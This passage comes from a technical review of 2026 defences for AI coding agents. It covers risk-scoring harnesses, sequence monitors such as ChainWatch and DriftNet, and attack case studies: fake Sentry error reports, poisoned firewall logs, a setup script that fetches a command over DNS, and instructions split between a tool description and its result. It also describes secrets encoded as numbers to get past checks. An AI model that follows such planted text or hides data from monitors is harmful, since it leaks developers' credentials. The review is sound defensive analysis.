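Because of the multiplication, the same signs of injection add 0.28 points to a mildly dangerous call and 0.84 to a very dangerous one. The session rating rises after recent high-risk events or unusually fast activity, such as ten calls to one tool within five seconds.

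ClawSentry classifies some calls before calculating a score. It rates a call as critical if a high-danger tool acts on a credential or system file, even if the session looks innocent. It rates an ordinary read of a project file as low risk unless there are signs of injection. For the remaining calls, the score mainly helps decide how much review they need.

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects agents handling loans, insurance and other financial work. The system gives each tool call several scores and always uses the largest. One score depends on the tool's permission tier, with the four tiers set at 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80. Others depend on warning signs, including 0.85 for a dangerous argument and up to 0.60 for a suspicious order of calls. A call to a top-tier tool therefore never scores below 0.80, but a suspicious order of calls cannot raise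 its score any further.

FinHarness uses the score to choose which model judges the call. The score would be a poor way to decide what to block, but the judge makes that decision. FinHarness adds up the scores of the last five steps and uses a stronger, more expensive judge if the total exceeds 1.0. One top-tier call and one second-tier call add up to 1.10, which brings in the stronger judge without any evidence of an attack, while five simple reads add up to only 0.50. The floor ensures that the system examines sensitive calls more carefully.

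### Further checks before a block

The threshold formula assumes that the harness must either allow a call or block it. If it can run another check first, a low threshold costs less, because a harmless call that crosses it may still run. Anthropic's two-stage classifier works this way. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, use three stages:

1. Fixed rules score the call from 0 to 1, based on the tool, its arguments and the files involved. The harness allows calls below 0.3 and blocks those at 0.7 or above.
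2. A judge model reads the remaining calls along with the agent's recent reasoning, and labels each one safe, uncertain or unsafe.
3. For uncertain calls, the judge considers whether the user's request or an injected instruction was the more likely cause.

The checks become stricter when a session looks suspicious. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions violated a rule, the harness stops approving calls by the rules alone and sends even a call scoring 0.1 to the judge. SafeHarness also sorts tools into five tiers, from read-only to destructive. After it confirms an injection, it restores an earlier state and withdraws the destructive tools. After further detections, it removes network access and then the ability to run programs. It restores one level after five safe actions in a row.

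Lin and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks, with and without attacks. With DeepSeek's chat model in a standard agent loop, the attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 26.4%, while the task completion rate fell only from 95.3% to 94.3%. In a setup where a second model criticised each proposed action, completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. The tools were simulated, and the right response to most of the benchmark's tasks is to refuse, so the results are weak evidence of how often the system would interrupt ordinary programming.

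Later stages also take more time and money, so it helps if the rules can decide most calls. In one set of ClawSentry tests, the monitor decided about 86% of 8,310 events without using a model. Only 114 reached its most thorough reviewer, which can read files and the session's history but cannot run commands or change anything.

### How much legitimate work stricter checks block

Jia and colleagues compared several guards on 107 legitimate requests and 107 attacks. The guards included GuardAgent, InferAct and LlamaFirewall, existing safety systems that the researchers adapted for finance.

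| Guard | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 41.1% | 38.3% |
| FinHarness | 39.3% | 15.0% |
| FinHarness, always using the stronger judge | 37.4% | 8.4% |
| LlamaFirewall, warnings only | 50.5% | 40.2% |
| LlamaFirewall, warnings treated as blocks | 26.2% | 5.6% |
| GuardAgent | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| InferAct | 8.4% | 0.9% |

The two LlamaFirewall rows use the same recorded warnings, so the difference between them comes from the stricter rule. Blocking on every warning would have stopped most of the successful attacks but cut approvals almost in half. GuardAgent and InferAct stopped nearly everything, including most legitimate work. FinHarness was much better at stopping attacks while still approving legitimate requests, although the agent approved fewer than half of those requests even without it. Each request accounts for about one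 percentage point, so small differences between rows mean little.

ClawSentry had a smaller effect on legitimate work. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, tested it on malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Across five combinations of agent and model, the attack success rate fell from 33.5–49.7% to 9.1–15.0%. With harmless skills and tasks, the protected agents completed 98.7% of the work.

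The tiers account for only part of ClawSentry's protection. ClawSentry also reviews each package before its first use, and removing that review raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 23.7% in a smaller test. No comparison removed the tiers alone. The attackers also didn't adapt to ClawSentry's rules, so an attacker who studied them might do better.

The threshold formula requires false positive and false negative rates, but the false positive rates that Pan and colleagues report cannot be used to estimate how many harmless calls their system blocks. Using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, they report 36.68% false positives and 3.93% false negatives. Each false positive figure equals 100% minus the system's task success rate elsewhere in the paper, so it includes every task the agent failed, whatever the reason. In the same table, an agent with no defence has a false positive rate of 43.26%, even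 though it blocks nothing. The comparison does show that the defended agent completed more tasks than the undefended one. Each false negative figure equals the system's attack success rate.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The threshold formula works only if *p* is a probability, meaning that about 5% of the calls that a check scores at 0.05 are hijacked. Most of the systems above don't meet this requirement. Jia and colleagues set their scores by hand to rank risks, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of such calls are hijacked. A threshold of 0.01 on such a scale could block nearly every call.

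One solution is to calibrate the scores against known outcomes. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) does this for a small model that hands difficult steps to a stronger one. Younesi trains a program to predict when the small model will make a mistake, then uses separate data to adjust those predictions to match the actual failure rate. The system also requires more confidence before the small model may change or delete anything. In a test of 52 tasks, wrong actions in the riskier tiers fell from 8 to 2.

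Calibration is harder for attacks than for ordinary mistakes. At the base rate assumed earlier, a sample of 10,000 real calls contains about one attack, which is too few to tell whether calls rated at 1% are hijacked 1% of the time. Developers can add artificial attacks, but then they have to correct for how rare real ones are. Attackers may also change their methods once a check catches them, which would make the old calibration unreliable.

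Another solution is to avoid probabilities. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) records the number of tool calls and the amount of text used in each past harmless run of similar tasks. It sets each limit at the level that 95% of those runs stayed within. Calls that change data, run programs or contact outsiders have a separate limit, so an agent can use up its sensitive calls long before it reaches its overall limit.

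When a run exceeds one of these limits, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half. It does not treat the excess as proof of an attack, because about 5% of harmless runs would exceed any one limit. It blocks a call outright if the call conflicts with something the user specified, such as an email recipient, or uses a tool outside the list for that kind of task. RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks, and the rate was at most 1.4% on the others. A limit on the number of calls is less useful against a quick theft, since reading a key and sending it out may take only two calls.

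### Tools that nobody has classified

A developer can connect an agent to an MCP server that is new to the harness. Since the server's own risk labels may be false, Younesi recommends checking them against a list that the user or company controls. This works for familiar tools but doesn't settle how to treat new ones.

The threshold formula gives cautious results when a tool's sensitivity is unknown. Suppose a tool has a 10% chance of being sensitive, with a loss of 99, and a 90% chance of being largely harmless, with a loss of 1. The average loss is 10.8, which gives a threshold of about 8.5%. The tool is probably harmless, but it belongs near the medium tier because the small chance that it is sensitive accounts for most of the expected loss.

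Some research systems are lenient with tools or tasks they don't recognize. When Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on an unfamiliar benchmark, they gave its unclassified tools a tier score of 0.04, lower than the 0.10 for reading data, to avoid tailoring the system to the test. In a real product, this would give a malicious server's new tool the mildest treatment. RATION has a similar weakness because it permits every tool and applies its loosest limits when a task is unfamiliar.

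The harness could instead test a server before using it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program that checks servers for abilities such as running commands, writing files and contacting the network. The program can search a server's code and descriptions for patterns that suggest these abilities, or run the server in a sandbox and record what it does.

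They tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code search found risky abilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, which it could not analyse. The sandbox test flagged all nine, but the set contained no safe servers, so they could not measure how often the program would flag a harmless one. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same score despite having different flaws, so the score may partly reflect something that any JavaScript server does when it runs.

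The program can also detect a tool's abilities but underestimate their danger. It flagged 74.7% of 491 poisoned tool samples from MCPTox, but rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk. A harness that relied on those ratings would have put most of the poisoned tools in its most lenient tier.

### Guards that users switch off

A strict check protects only the users who leave it on. In the million-call example, the strict setting catches about 98 of the 100 attacks and the lenient one about 94. If the extra interruptions led 4% of users to turn off all checks, the strict setting would lose its advantage, assuming attacks affect all users equally. Many Claude Code users already bypass permission checks, so this risk is realistic.

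Designers can reduce interruptions by limiting the strict setting to a small tier of tools. They can also soften the response when a call crosses the threshold. RATION prompts the agent to reconsider, while FinHarness lets an uncertain call go ahead but shows the agent the warning signs it found. With this feedback, the agent itself refused more of the attacks.

Responses milder than blocking can also let more attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues compared ways for ClawSentry to respond to a suspicious skill package, using about 60 test cases for each. When it blocked the package, 8.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 18.6% of the tasks. With only a warning, those figures rose to 24.6% and 21.1%. The agent therefore completed roughly one more task, but about nine more attacks succeeded, perhaps because the agent had already read the malicious instructions when the warning arrived.

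## June to August 2026: attacks in which every step looks routine

A low blocking threshold helps only if hijacked calls look at least slightly riskier than harmless ones. In the million-call example, a hijacked call that looked exactly like the harmless ones would keep its starting risk of 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold for sensitive tools, so the check would let it through. In the summer of 2026, researchers demonstrated several attacks whose calls look almost the same as harmless ones.

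### False error reports that look like repair advice

Sentry is a monitoring service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website sends its reports using a public key, which is in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. The key lets its holder submit reports but not read them. Anyone who copies it can submit a false report and choose most of its contents.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can use such a report to run code on a developer's machine. Tenet, a company that sells security for AI agents, calls the attack agentjacking. It works as follows:

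1. The attacker copies the key from a company's website and sends Sentry a false error report. The report includes a "Resolution" section, laid out like Sentry's own advice, with a command that runs a package from npm.
2. A developer at the company asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors.
3. The agent fetches the errors through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the false report.
4. The agent takes the planted text for repair advice and runs the command. The attacker's package then runs with the developer's permissions.

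As in the 2025 attack through GitHub issues, the MCP server works as intended. But in that attack the agent opened private repositories, which didn't fit the user's request. Here the developer has asked for repairs, which normally involve running commands.

A scan of the tool result would find an error message followed by a suggested command. Many genuine error messages look the same, so flagging them all would cause constant false alarms. An approval check would receive a request to fix errors and a command to run a package. Anthropic's classifier would have slightly more reason to block the command, because its exception for installing packages covers only those the project already lists.

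The agent receives the attacker's advice in the same format as Sentry's own guidance. The attack would be obvious to anyone who knew that a stranger had sent the advice through a key that anyone can use.

### What Tenet's numbers measure

Tenet's three main figures describe different things:

| Figure | What it counts | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Those with a public Sentry key that Tenet judged open to false reports | Whether they connect a coding agent to Sentry, or let it run commands |
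| More than 100 agents | Agents that ran Tenet's test package | Actual theft of credentials by an attacker |
| 85% | The success rate in Tenet's controlled tests | The chance that a false report sent to a random company would work |

Tenet found the 2,388 exposed organisations by searching websites' code and databases of internet scans, according to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*. Only 71 of them had websites among the million most popular.

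The second figure is stronger evidence, because the agents belonged to real organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet's package looked for credentials in environment variables, checked the sizes of configuration files for cloud services, and sent a summary of what it found to Tenet's server. A malicious package could have sent the credentials themselves. Pinggy, a software company, says on its blog that the organisations had consented. In its own summary of the research, Tenet says only that the testing was controlled.

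The 85% is harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives it as the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it to Claude Code alone. The rate is also weak evidence about today's default settings. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the validation period ended on 17 June, about two months before Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

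Tenet goes too far in claiming that the attack is invisible to every security control, and it has a commercial reason to make that claim, since its products monitor agents as they run. A sandbox without network access would have prevented the download, and a developer who read the command could have refused it. Pinggy reports that in most of the failed attempts, the agent asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar package. Tenet's free hardening tool, Agent-JackStop, relies partly on the same measure. According to Callahan, it makes Claude Code and Cursor get a person's approval before running commands that came from outside tools.

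Tenet's claim about firewalls and software that monitors the whole machine is more convincing. These tools mostly look for unauthorised activity, but here a permitted agent downloads a package from a public registry, as developers do every day.

Tenet also told the agents in their system prompts not to trust tool output, but they ran the package anyway. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Tenet's Barak Sternberg said that an agent investigating a problem treats the fix as the conclusion of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. This is plausible, but the warning may also have been too general to outweigh a specific instruction that looked relevant. Either way, developers shouldn't rely on such a warning alone.

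### Who should fix it

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to change the underlying design, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one string from Tenet's test, which an attacker could avoid by using different wording. HEAL Security adds that Sentry pointed to protections on the model's side instead of changing the design.

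Sentry is right that it can't reliably separate malicious reports from real ones by their wording. But it knows which parts of a report came from outside, and its MCP server could label them. Tenet's failed warnings suggest that a model might ignore such labels. The harness could still use them, for instance by requiring approval for any command in labelled text.

Sternberg doesn't think Sentry can solve the problem alone, because it can't access a customer's session once the data leaves its server. Anthropic knows too little about each company to tell a legitimate new package from a malicious one. Sternberg compares this to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had agreed who was responsible for what. In the meantime, he advises companies to list the data their agents read, starting with the tools that return text from the public.

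### Blocked requests that still reach the agent

In August 2026, Tenet presented related attacks at the security conference DEF CON under the name Ghostjacking. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes three of them.

The first used Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. An attacker sends a request containing planted instructions, and Cloudflare's firewall blocks it but copies it word for word into a log. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent reads the instructions, points the company's domain at an address the attacker controls, and reports the problem as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

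An approval check is more likely to catch this attack than the Sentry attack. The analyst asked for a review, but the agent proposes to change where the company's web traffic goes. A check that compares the tool call with the analyst's request could detect the mismatch without any information about the log.

The second attack used Datadog, another monitoring service, and closely resembled agentjacking. Tenet found over 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and used a false alert to make Claude Code run a command that stole cloud credentials.

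The third complicates any defence that tracks where text came from. Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyses errors and suggests fixes. Tenet wrote a false report with a proposed fix, which Seer adopted as its own and passed to a coding agent. The advice now came from Sentry's software, so a label naming only the latest author would make it look trustworthy. The label would also have to record that Seer had based the fix on a stranger's text.

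Tenet used another AI agent to develop an attack. Each time the target model refused, the attacking agent used the refusal to find wording the target would accept. This was a laboratory test with two separate sessions, but it suggests that detailed explanations of refusals can help an attacker who can read them.

### A repository that fetches its harmful part later

An attacker can also give the agent a routine problem whose usual fix is dangerous. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, written for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. They asked whether an attacker who controlled only a public GitHub repository could take over the computer of someone who opened it with Claude Code.

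Their repository appeared to contain a tool for deploying software. The attack took five steps:

1. A developer gives Claude Code the link and asks it to get the project running. It reads the setup notes and installs the required packages.
2. Claude Code tries to use the program, which stops with an error. The message explains that the program needs to be initialised first and names the command for doing so.
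3. Claude Code runs that command, which starts a setup script in the repository.
4. The script looks up a text record in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, and runs the contents as a command.
5. The command opens a connection to the attacker's server and gives the attacker a command line on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions.

The attacker can then read every key in the environment and leave a way to return. The developer sees only two status lines, one that setup has started and one that the environment is ready.

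A scan of the tool results would find setup notes and an error message. Both are true, since the program won't run until the setup command has been run. Neither contains anything aimed at a language model, so a detector trained to recognise attempts to hijack an agent would have little to detect. An approval check would receive a request to get the project running, followed by the project's own setup command, which fits the request. This is a clear example of an attack hidden in routine setup instructions, which Willison had doubted auto mode could stop.

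The repository does not show everything the setup command will run. It contains a script that downloads text and runs it, which a careful reviewer would find suspicious. Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner would ever catch the attack because the harmful command is never in the repository, but a scanner could flag the script. Many of its warnings would be false alarms, since some legitimate installers also download and run code.

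A reviewer who finds the script still can't tell what the attacker will send, because the attacker can replace a harmless DNS record with a malicious one a week after the review. Hashing the repository, as Invariant Labs proposed for tool descriptions, wouldn't detect the change, because the attacker edits only the DNS record.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script it starts and anything the script fetches. A harness can read the script before running it. Checking what the script fetches is harder, because an attacker's server could return a harmless record when the harness checks it and a different one when the script runs. The harness can prevent this by saving the first answer and making the script use it.

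Limiting network access would be more dependable. A setup script running in a sandbox that blocks unfamiliar addresses could not give the attacker a connection, whatever the record contained. But installing packages also requires the network, and a developer who opens all network access for the installation and leaves it open for the next step loses the protection.

The post describes a working demonstration but gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often Claude Code would run the setup command without first reading the script. It also includes no reply from Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that the researchers advise developers to treat setup instructions in an unfamiliar repository as untrusted code, even when their AI tool recommends following them.

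### One instruction divided between a description and a result

Earlier tool-poisoning attacks put the whole malicious instruction in one place, where a scanner could look for it. In August 2026, ASSET Research Group published GhostSplice, a technique that splits the instruction across more than one place (The Hacker News, 2026).

The attacker runs an MCP server that the developer has already connected. The server offers a tool that supposedly checks file integrity. The tool's schema has four fields with meaningless names, and its description mentions no sensitive files. Later, the agent runs a project scan, and the result lists what belongs in each field, ostensibly so that the server can verify the files: the user's private SSH key, the project's source code, a file of customer data and the environment file. The agent reads the files, fills in the fields and calls the tool, which sends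 everything to the attacker.

A scan of the tool description would find an ordinary form, and a scan of the result would find a list of files and field names. The list should raise some suspicion because it includes a private key, but it looks like data for a check and contains no instruction to send anything to a stranger. A scanner has to read the description and the result together to recognise the theft, because the first shows where the data would go and the second shows which data would be sent.

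ASSET compared this with the same request made openly in one piece. Across eleven models tested through their APIs, the average rate at which models complied rose from 42% to 82% when ASSET split the request in two. The results for particular models and coding agents varied widely:

| Model and setup | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, request in one piece | 0% |
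| The same three models, request in two pieces | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Cursor, request in three pieces | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 in Cursor | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 in Claude Code | 0% |

If the eleven models include the three in the first row, those three account for about 27 of the 40 percentage points in the average increase, and the other eight would have gone from about 58% to 75%. Splitting the request helped the attacker less with those eight, mainly because they often complied with ASSET's undisguised requests.

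The three models that changed completely are also old by the standards of 2026. They seem to have learned to refuse an obvious theft, but not to recognise the same theft when it is split into steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 0% throughout the published table, so newer training may help. That score is not fully reassuring, though, because in one test Sonnet removed the obvious secrets but still sent source code that contained a working key.

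The harness seems to matter a great deal, since GPT-5.4 went from 100% to 0% depending on the product it ran in. The results don't show which part of Claude Code made the difference. Its approval classifier, its instructions to the model or the way it presents MCP tools could each explain the result. The comparison for Haiku is less clear, because ASSET changed both the product and the number of pieces.

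ASSET also found that the plainest planted text worked best. A form with blanks to fill in gave the model no claim to doubt, unlike an elaborate reason such as a compliance rule. In MCPTox, by contrast, attacks usually presented the harmful step as necessary for security or for the task.

The tests used isolated projects and fake credentials, and ASSET reported no real intrusion. The attack also works only if the developer has connected a malicious server, which the Sentry and 0DIN attacks don't require. A September paper, *Divide and Inject* (2026), relaxes that condition by placing two fragments, and a cue to combine them, in outside content that the agent retrieves through its tools.

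The final call is less routine than the steps before it, because it sends a private key to an outside server when the user never asked for that. An approval check that inspects the arguments would find the key. Splitting the instruction hides the attacker's intent from a scanner, but an SSH key still has a recognisable format. Source code and customer records are harder to judge, because a tool might have good reasons to receive them. The check would need to take into account which files the values came from, who runs the server and whether the user wanted it to have them.

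An attacker can also disguise the stolen secrets. In June, ASSET demonstrated Ghostcommit, in which a project's instruction file pointed the agent to an image containing a hidden instruction. The agent then wrote the secrets from the environment file into the source code as a series of whole numbers. A check that searched the new code for passwords would have found only numbers. To identify them as secrets, it would also have needed to see that the agent had read the environment file earlier.

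The Hacker News reports no response to GhostSplice from the companies whose products ASSET tested. It cites OpenAI's existing guidance that organisations should vet outside MCP servers. ASSET proposes a stricter rule that any value from one tool's output must be checked before it enters another tool's arguments. Coding agents move data this way in almost every session, so the harness has to decide which transfers matter based on what happened earlier in the session.

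## July to November 2026: recognising credential theft from the order of tool calls

When an attacker uses a coding agent to steal a credential, the agent usually reads text that the attacker planted, searches for credentials, reads one, sometimes encodes it, and sends it out. Each stage can look like ordinary work, so in the second half of 2026 several research teams tried to recognise the theft from the order of the stages.

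The five-call bug-fixing session described earlier can become a theft without any change in the tools the agent uses:

| Call | Harmless session | Hijacked session |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the issue | The issue describes a bug | The issue also contains planted instructions |
| 2. Search the source code | The agent looks for the faulty function | The agent looks for settings that hold passwords |
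| 3. Read a configuration file | It learns which test database to use | It copies the database password |
| 4. Run a shell command | It runs the tests | It turns the password into a list of numbers |
| 5. Push a branch | It shares the corrected code | It puts the numbers in a public repository |

Both sessions would produce the same log of tool names. As in the Ghostcommit attack, only a monitor that keeps a record of the earlier read can identify the numbers as a password.

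*NEXUS* (2026) measures the effect of this memory in 120 sessions. A safety monitor missed every critical turn when it judged each turn separately, but caught them all when it kept a record of the session. In one session, an early turn exposed a sensitive item and a later turn made a plain network request. The request broke no rule by itself, but the monitor flagged it because of the recorded exposure.

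The contrast is perfect partly because the test was designed so that no single step contained the whole unsafe pattern. The rule also fires when any exposed item coincides with a step that sends data, so it might stop the harmless session above too.

### How harmless tools form a harmful chain

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Parasites in the Toolchain* why checking each tool separately fails. They call the attack a parasitic toolchain because the attacker attaches steps to a task the user wanted done.

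In their example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a security conference. One post contains instructions disguised as a routine diagnostic. The agent reads the post, opens the user's MCP configuration file, which holds API keys, and emails its contents to the attacker. The user still gets the posts. None of the three tools is faulty or malicious, and none could carry out the theft alone. The tool that fetches posts can't open local files, and the file reader can't send email, but the agent can pass data between them.

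The researchers blame two gaps in MCP. The protocol doesn't stop outside text from influencing the next tool call, and it doesn't restrict tools to what the current task needs. Shen and colleagues also classify parasitic toolchains as a form of prompt injection and recommend that the harness isolate outside text.

Zhao and colleagues collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers to find out how common the tools needed for such a theft are. A language model flagged 5,666 as potentially risky based on their descriptions, and tests in Cursor, with manual checks, confirmed 1,062 of them. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two could do all three, so a reviewer who looked at one tool at a time would hardly ever find one that could carry out the whole theft. One of the two runs shell commands, which coding agents can do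 without any MCP server.

The researchers then built ten chains from popular tools and ran each ten times in Cursor, with confirmation prompts switched off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Chains worked best when the tools had related purposes. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection.

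The choice of model mattered more. Across five clients and three styles of planted text, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model behaves similarly in every client, but GPT-4.1 is an exception in their results, leaking data in 9 of 15 attempts in Codex and only 3 of 60 in the other clients.

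### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor that keeps a record of earlier tool calls can combine clues that are too weak to act on separately. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which starts with the odds of theft and multiplies them by how many times more likely each new observation is during theft than during legitimate work.

Assume that the odds of a session involving credential theft start at 1 to 10,000, and that each of the five calls is three times as likely in a session with theft as in one without.

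| After call | Odds of theft | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 to 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 9 to 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 27 to 10,000 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 81 to 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 243 to 10,000 | 2.4% |

With the 1% threshold that the formula gave for sensitive tools, the monitor flags the session only at the fifth call, which sends the password. The monitor therefore has to score that call before it runs, because an alarm after the call would come too late to stop the password being sent.

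About 41 of every 42 sessions that score 2.4% are harmless. Blocking them makes sense only because the threshold was set by counting a theft as 99 times as bad as a needless block. A theft with fewer steps is harder to catch this way. If the agent goes straight from reading a key to sending it, two such clues bring the probability to only 0.09%.

The multiplication also assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that the monitor learns nothing from one call about whether an honest agent would make the next. But a single honest task often explains several calls. An agent fixing a database bug has to read the configuration file, run the tests and push the result. Once it has read the file for that reason, the other two calls are expected. If the last three calls count as one clue, counting them separately makes the odds nine times too high. The corrected odds reach only 27 to 10,000, and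 the session never crosses the threshold.

A connection between two calls can also be much stronger evidence than either call alone. Suppose the monitor detects the password from the third call inside the branch in the fifth, and that this is 100 times more likely if credentials are being stolen than if they aren't. The odds of theft then rise from 81:10,000 to 8,100:10,000, a probability of about 45%.

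Another weakness of this method is that it ignores the order of the tool calls, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. An agent that pushes a branch and then reads a password gets the same score as one that reads the password first. To use the order, a monitor needs some model of how a theft develops.

### ChainWatch: six stages and five rules

Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, propose such a model. They divide an attack through MCP into six stages:

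| Stage | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | The agent lists tools and tries several quickly |
| 2. Trust building | Ordinary calls with little sensitive data |
| 3. Injection | A tool result contains instructions, or a tool behaves differently from its description |
| 4. Escalation | Calls go from reading to writing, or involve more sensitive data |
| 5. Lateral movement | Data crosses between servers, or the agent edits an MCP configuration |
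| 6. Exfiltration | A network call carries data from an earlier read |

The monitor would sit between the agent and its MCP servers and process each call in three steps.

First, it turns the call and its result into 20 numbers. These describe the kind of action, the sensitivity of the arguments, the timing, and whether data came from an earlier call. They also record warning signs in the result, such as commands addressed to the model or a tool description that has changed.

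Second, a hidden Markov model assigns the call to a stage. This kind of statistical model describes a process that passes through states nobody can observe directly. It infers the most likely series of states from the visible signs each state tends to produce and how often one state follows another. In ChainWatch, the hidden states are the six stages and the visible signs are the 20 numbers. In the model, an attack generally moves forward, usually by no more than two stages at a time, and occasionally steps back.

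Third, five rules examine the stages of the last ten calls:

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance followed directly by access to sensitive data | Warning |
| Sensitive data moving while the agent uses two or more servers | Warning |
| A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| A late-stage read followed within five calls by a network call carrying the data | Block |
| A change to a configuration at stage 4 or later | Block |

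In the credential-harvest scenario, the agent lists its tools (stage 1), reads the environment variables (stage 4), reads the SSH configuration (stage 4) and posts the results to a web address (stage 6). The second call triggers the reconnaissance warning. The fourth triggers the rule about reading and then sending, so ChainWatch blocks it before the data leaves.

No such system was running when Narayan and colleagues wrote the paper. They presented a design and traced five published attacks through it by hand. They chose the feature values themselves because they knew of no dataset of labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack. They also had no data for setting the probabilities in the hidden Markov model. The exercise therefore produced no error rates. It shows what the rules would do if the model assigned the right stages, but not how often the model would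 assign them correctly.

The credential-harvest scenario itself gives a reason to doubt that, because it jumps from stage 1 to stage 4. The model is supposed to assign this jump a low probability, so the evidence in the second call would have to be strong enough to outweigh it.

False alarms are also likely. Agents ask for a list of tools whenever they connect to an MCP server, so a harmless session that begins by reading a configuration file could set off the reconnaissance warning. Narayan and colleagues expect the multi-server rule to cause problems in companies whose normal work spans many services.

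ChainWatch also observes only MCP traffic, so it misses calls to the built-in tools that coding agents usually use to read files and run commands. Better data wouldn't fix this. In the hijacked session above, it might record the issue and the push but none of the three calls between them. The harness would have to send ChainWatch those calls too.

### DriftNet: finding the step where the attack entered

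In September 2026, two researchers at Northern Arizona University described a detector trained on the kind of data that ChainWatch had lacked. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, used their own collection of 12,536 artificial agent sessions, called AgentDrift. A language model generated the sessions, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Each of the 71,024 steps has one of four labels:

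- Benign: the step serves the user's task.
- Injection point: the tool result contains the planted instruction.
- Hijacked: the action serves the attacker.
- Failed injection: the result contains a planted instruction, but the agent doesn't follow it.

After an attack, an investigator can use the labels to identify which source to distrust and which actions to undo. A verdict on the whole session doesn't provide that information.

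DriftNet converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then adds four features that record whether the agent's action involves an email address or website outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network reads the whole session in both directions, because a strange action may only make sense given an earlier tool result, and a suspicious result only matters if the agent later follows it.

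Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 sessions whose tasks did not appear in the training data. It flagged 763 of the 775 successful attacks, including 98.5% of the 134 that aimed to steal data. It raised 14 false alarms in the other 947 sessions. It flagged none of the 218 sessions in which the agent resisted an attack. In 98.7% of the attacked sessions, it found the exact step where the injection entered.

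They compared it with a simple detector that counts features such as suspicious words and outside recipients, without regard to order:

| Type of attack | Simple detector | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Every later step serves the attacker | 90.2% caught | 99.8% caught |
| The agent obeys for one or two steps, then returns to its task | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| The agent continues its task and obeys later | 17.1% | 93.2% |

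The gap is largest where a few harmful steps are mixed with legitimate ones, as they would be in most credential thefts. Eight of DriftNet's twelve misses were delayed attacks. In eleven of the twelve, the harmful action stayed inside the user's own systems, so the features for outside addresses could not detect it. Nine of the misses may be due to faults in the data, since the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction.

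DriftNet's scores would need calibrating before they could go into the threshold formula. It gave eleven of the twelve attacks it missed a probability below 12%, and twelve of its fourteen false alarms a probability above 99%.

The tested version of DriftNet also reads completed logs, so it can help an investigator but can't stop a password from being stolen. The test sessions had only 3 to 11 steps, whereas a coding job can run to dozens. A successful attack occurred in 45% of the test sessions. DriftNet falsely flagged 3.1% of the coding sessions without a successful attack. If one in 10,000 real sessions involved a theft, that rate would produce about 310 false alarms for each theft.

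### What the detectors had learned

A month later, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested whether detectors like this work on unfamiliar data. DriftNet's code was not public, so they rebuilt its design. Their version did almost perfectly on AgentDrift, but on recorded AgentDojo sessions it did no better than chance at ranking hijacked sessions above harmless ones. The same design did well on AgentDojo when they trained it there, so the task was learnable.

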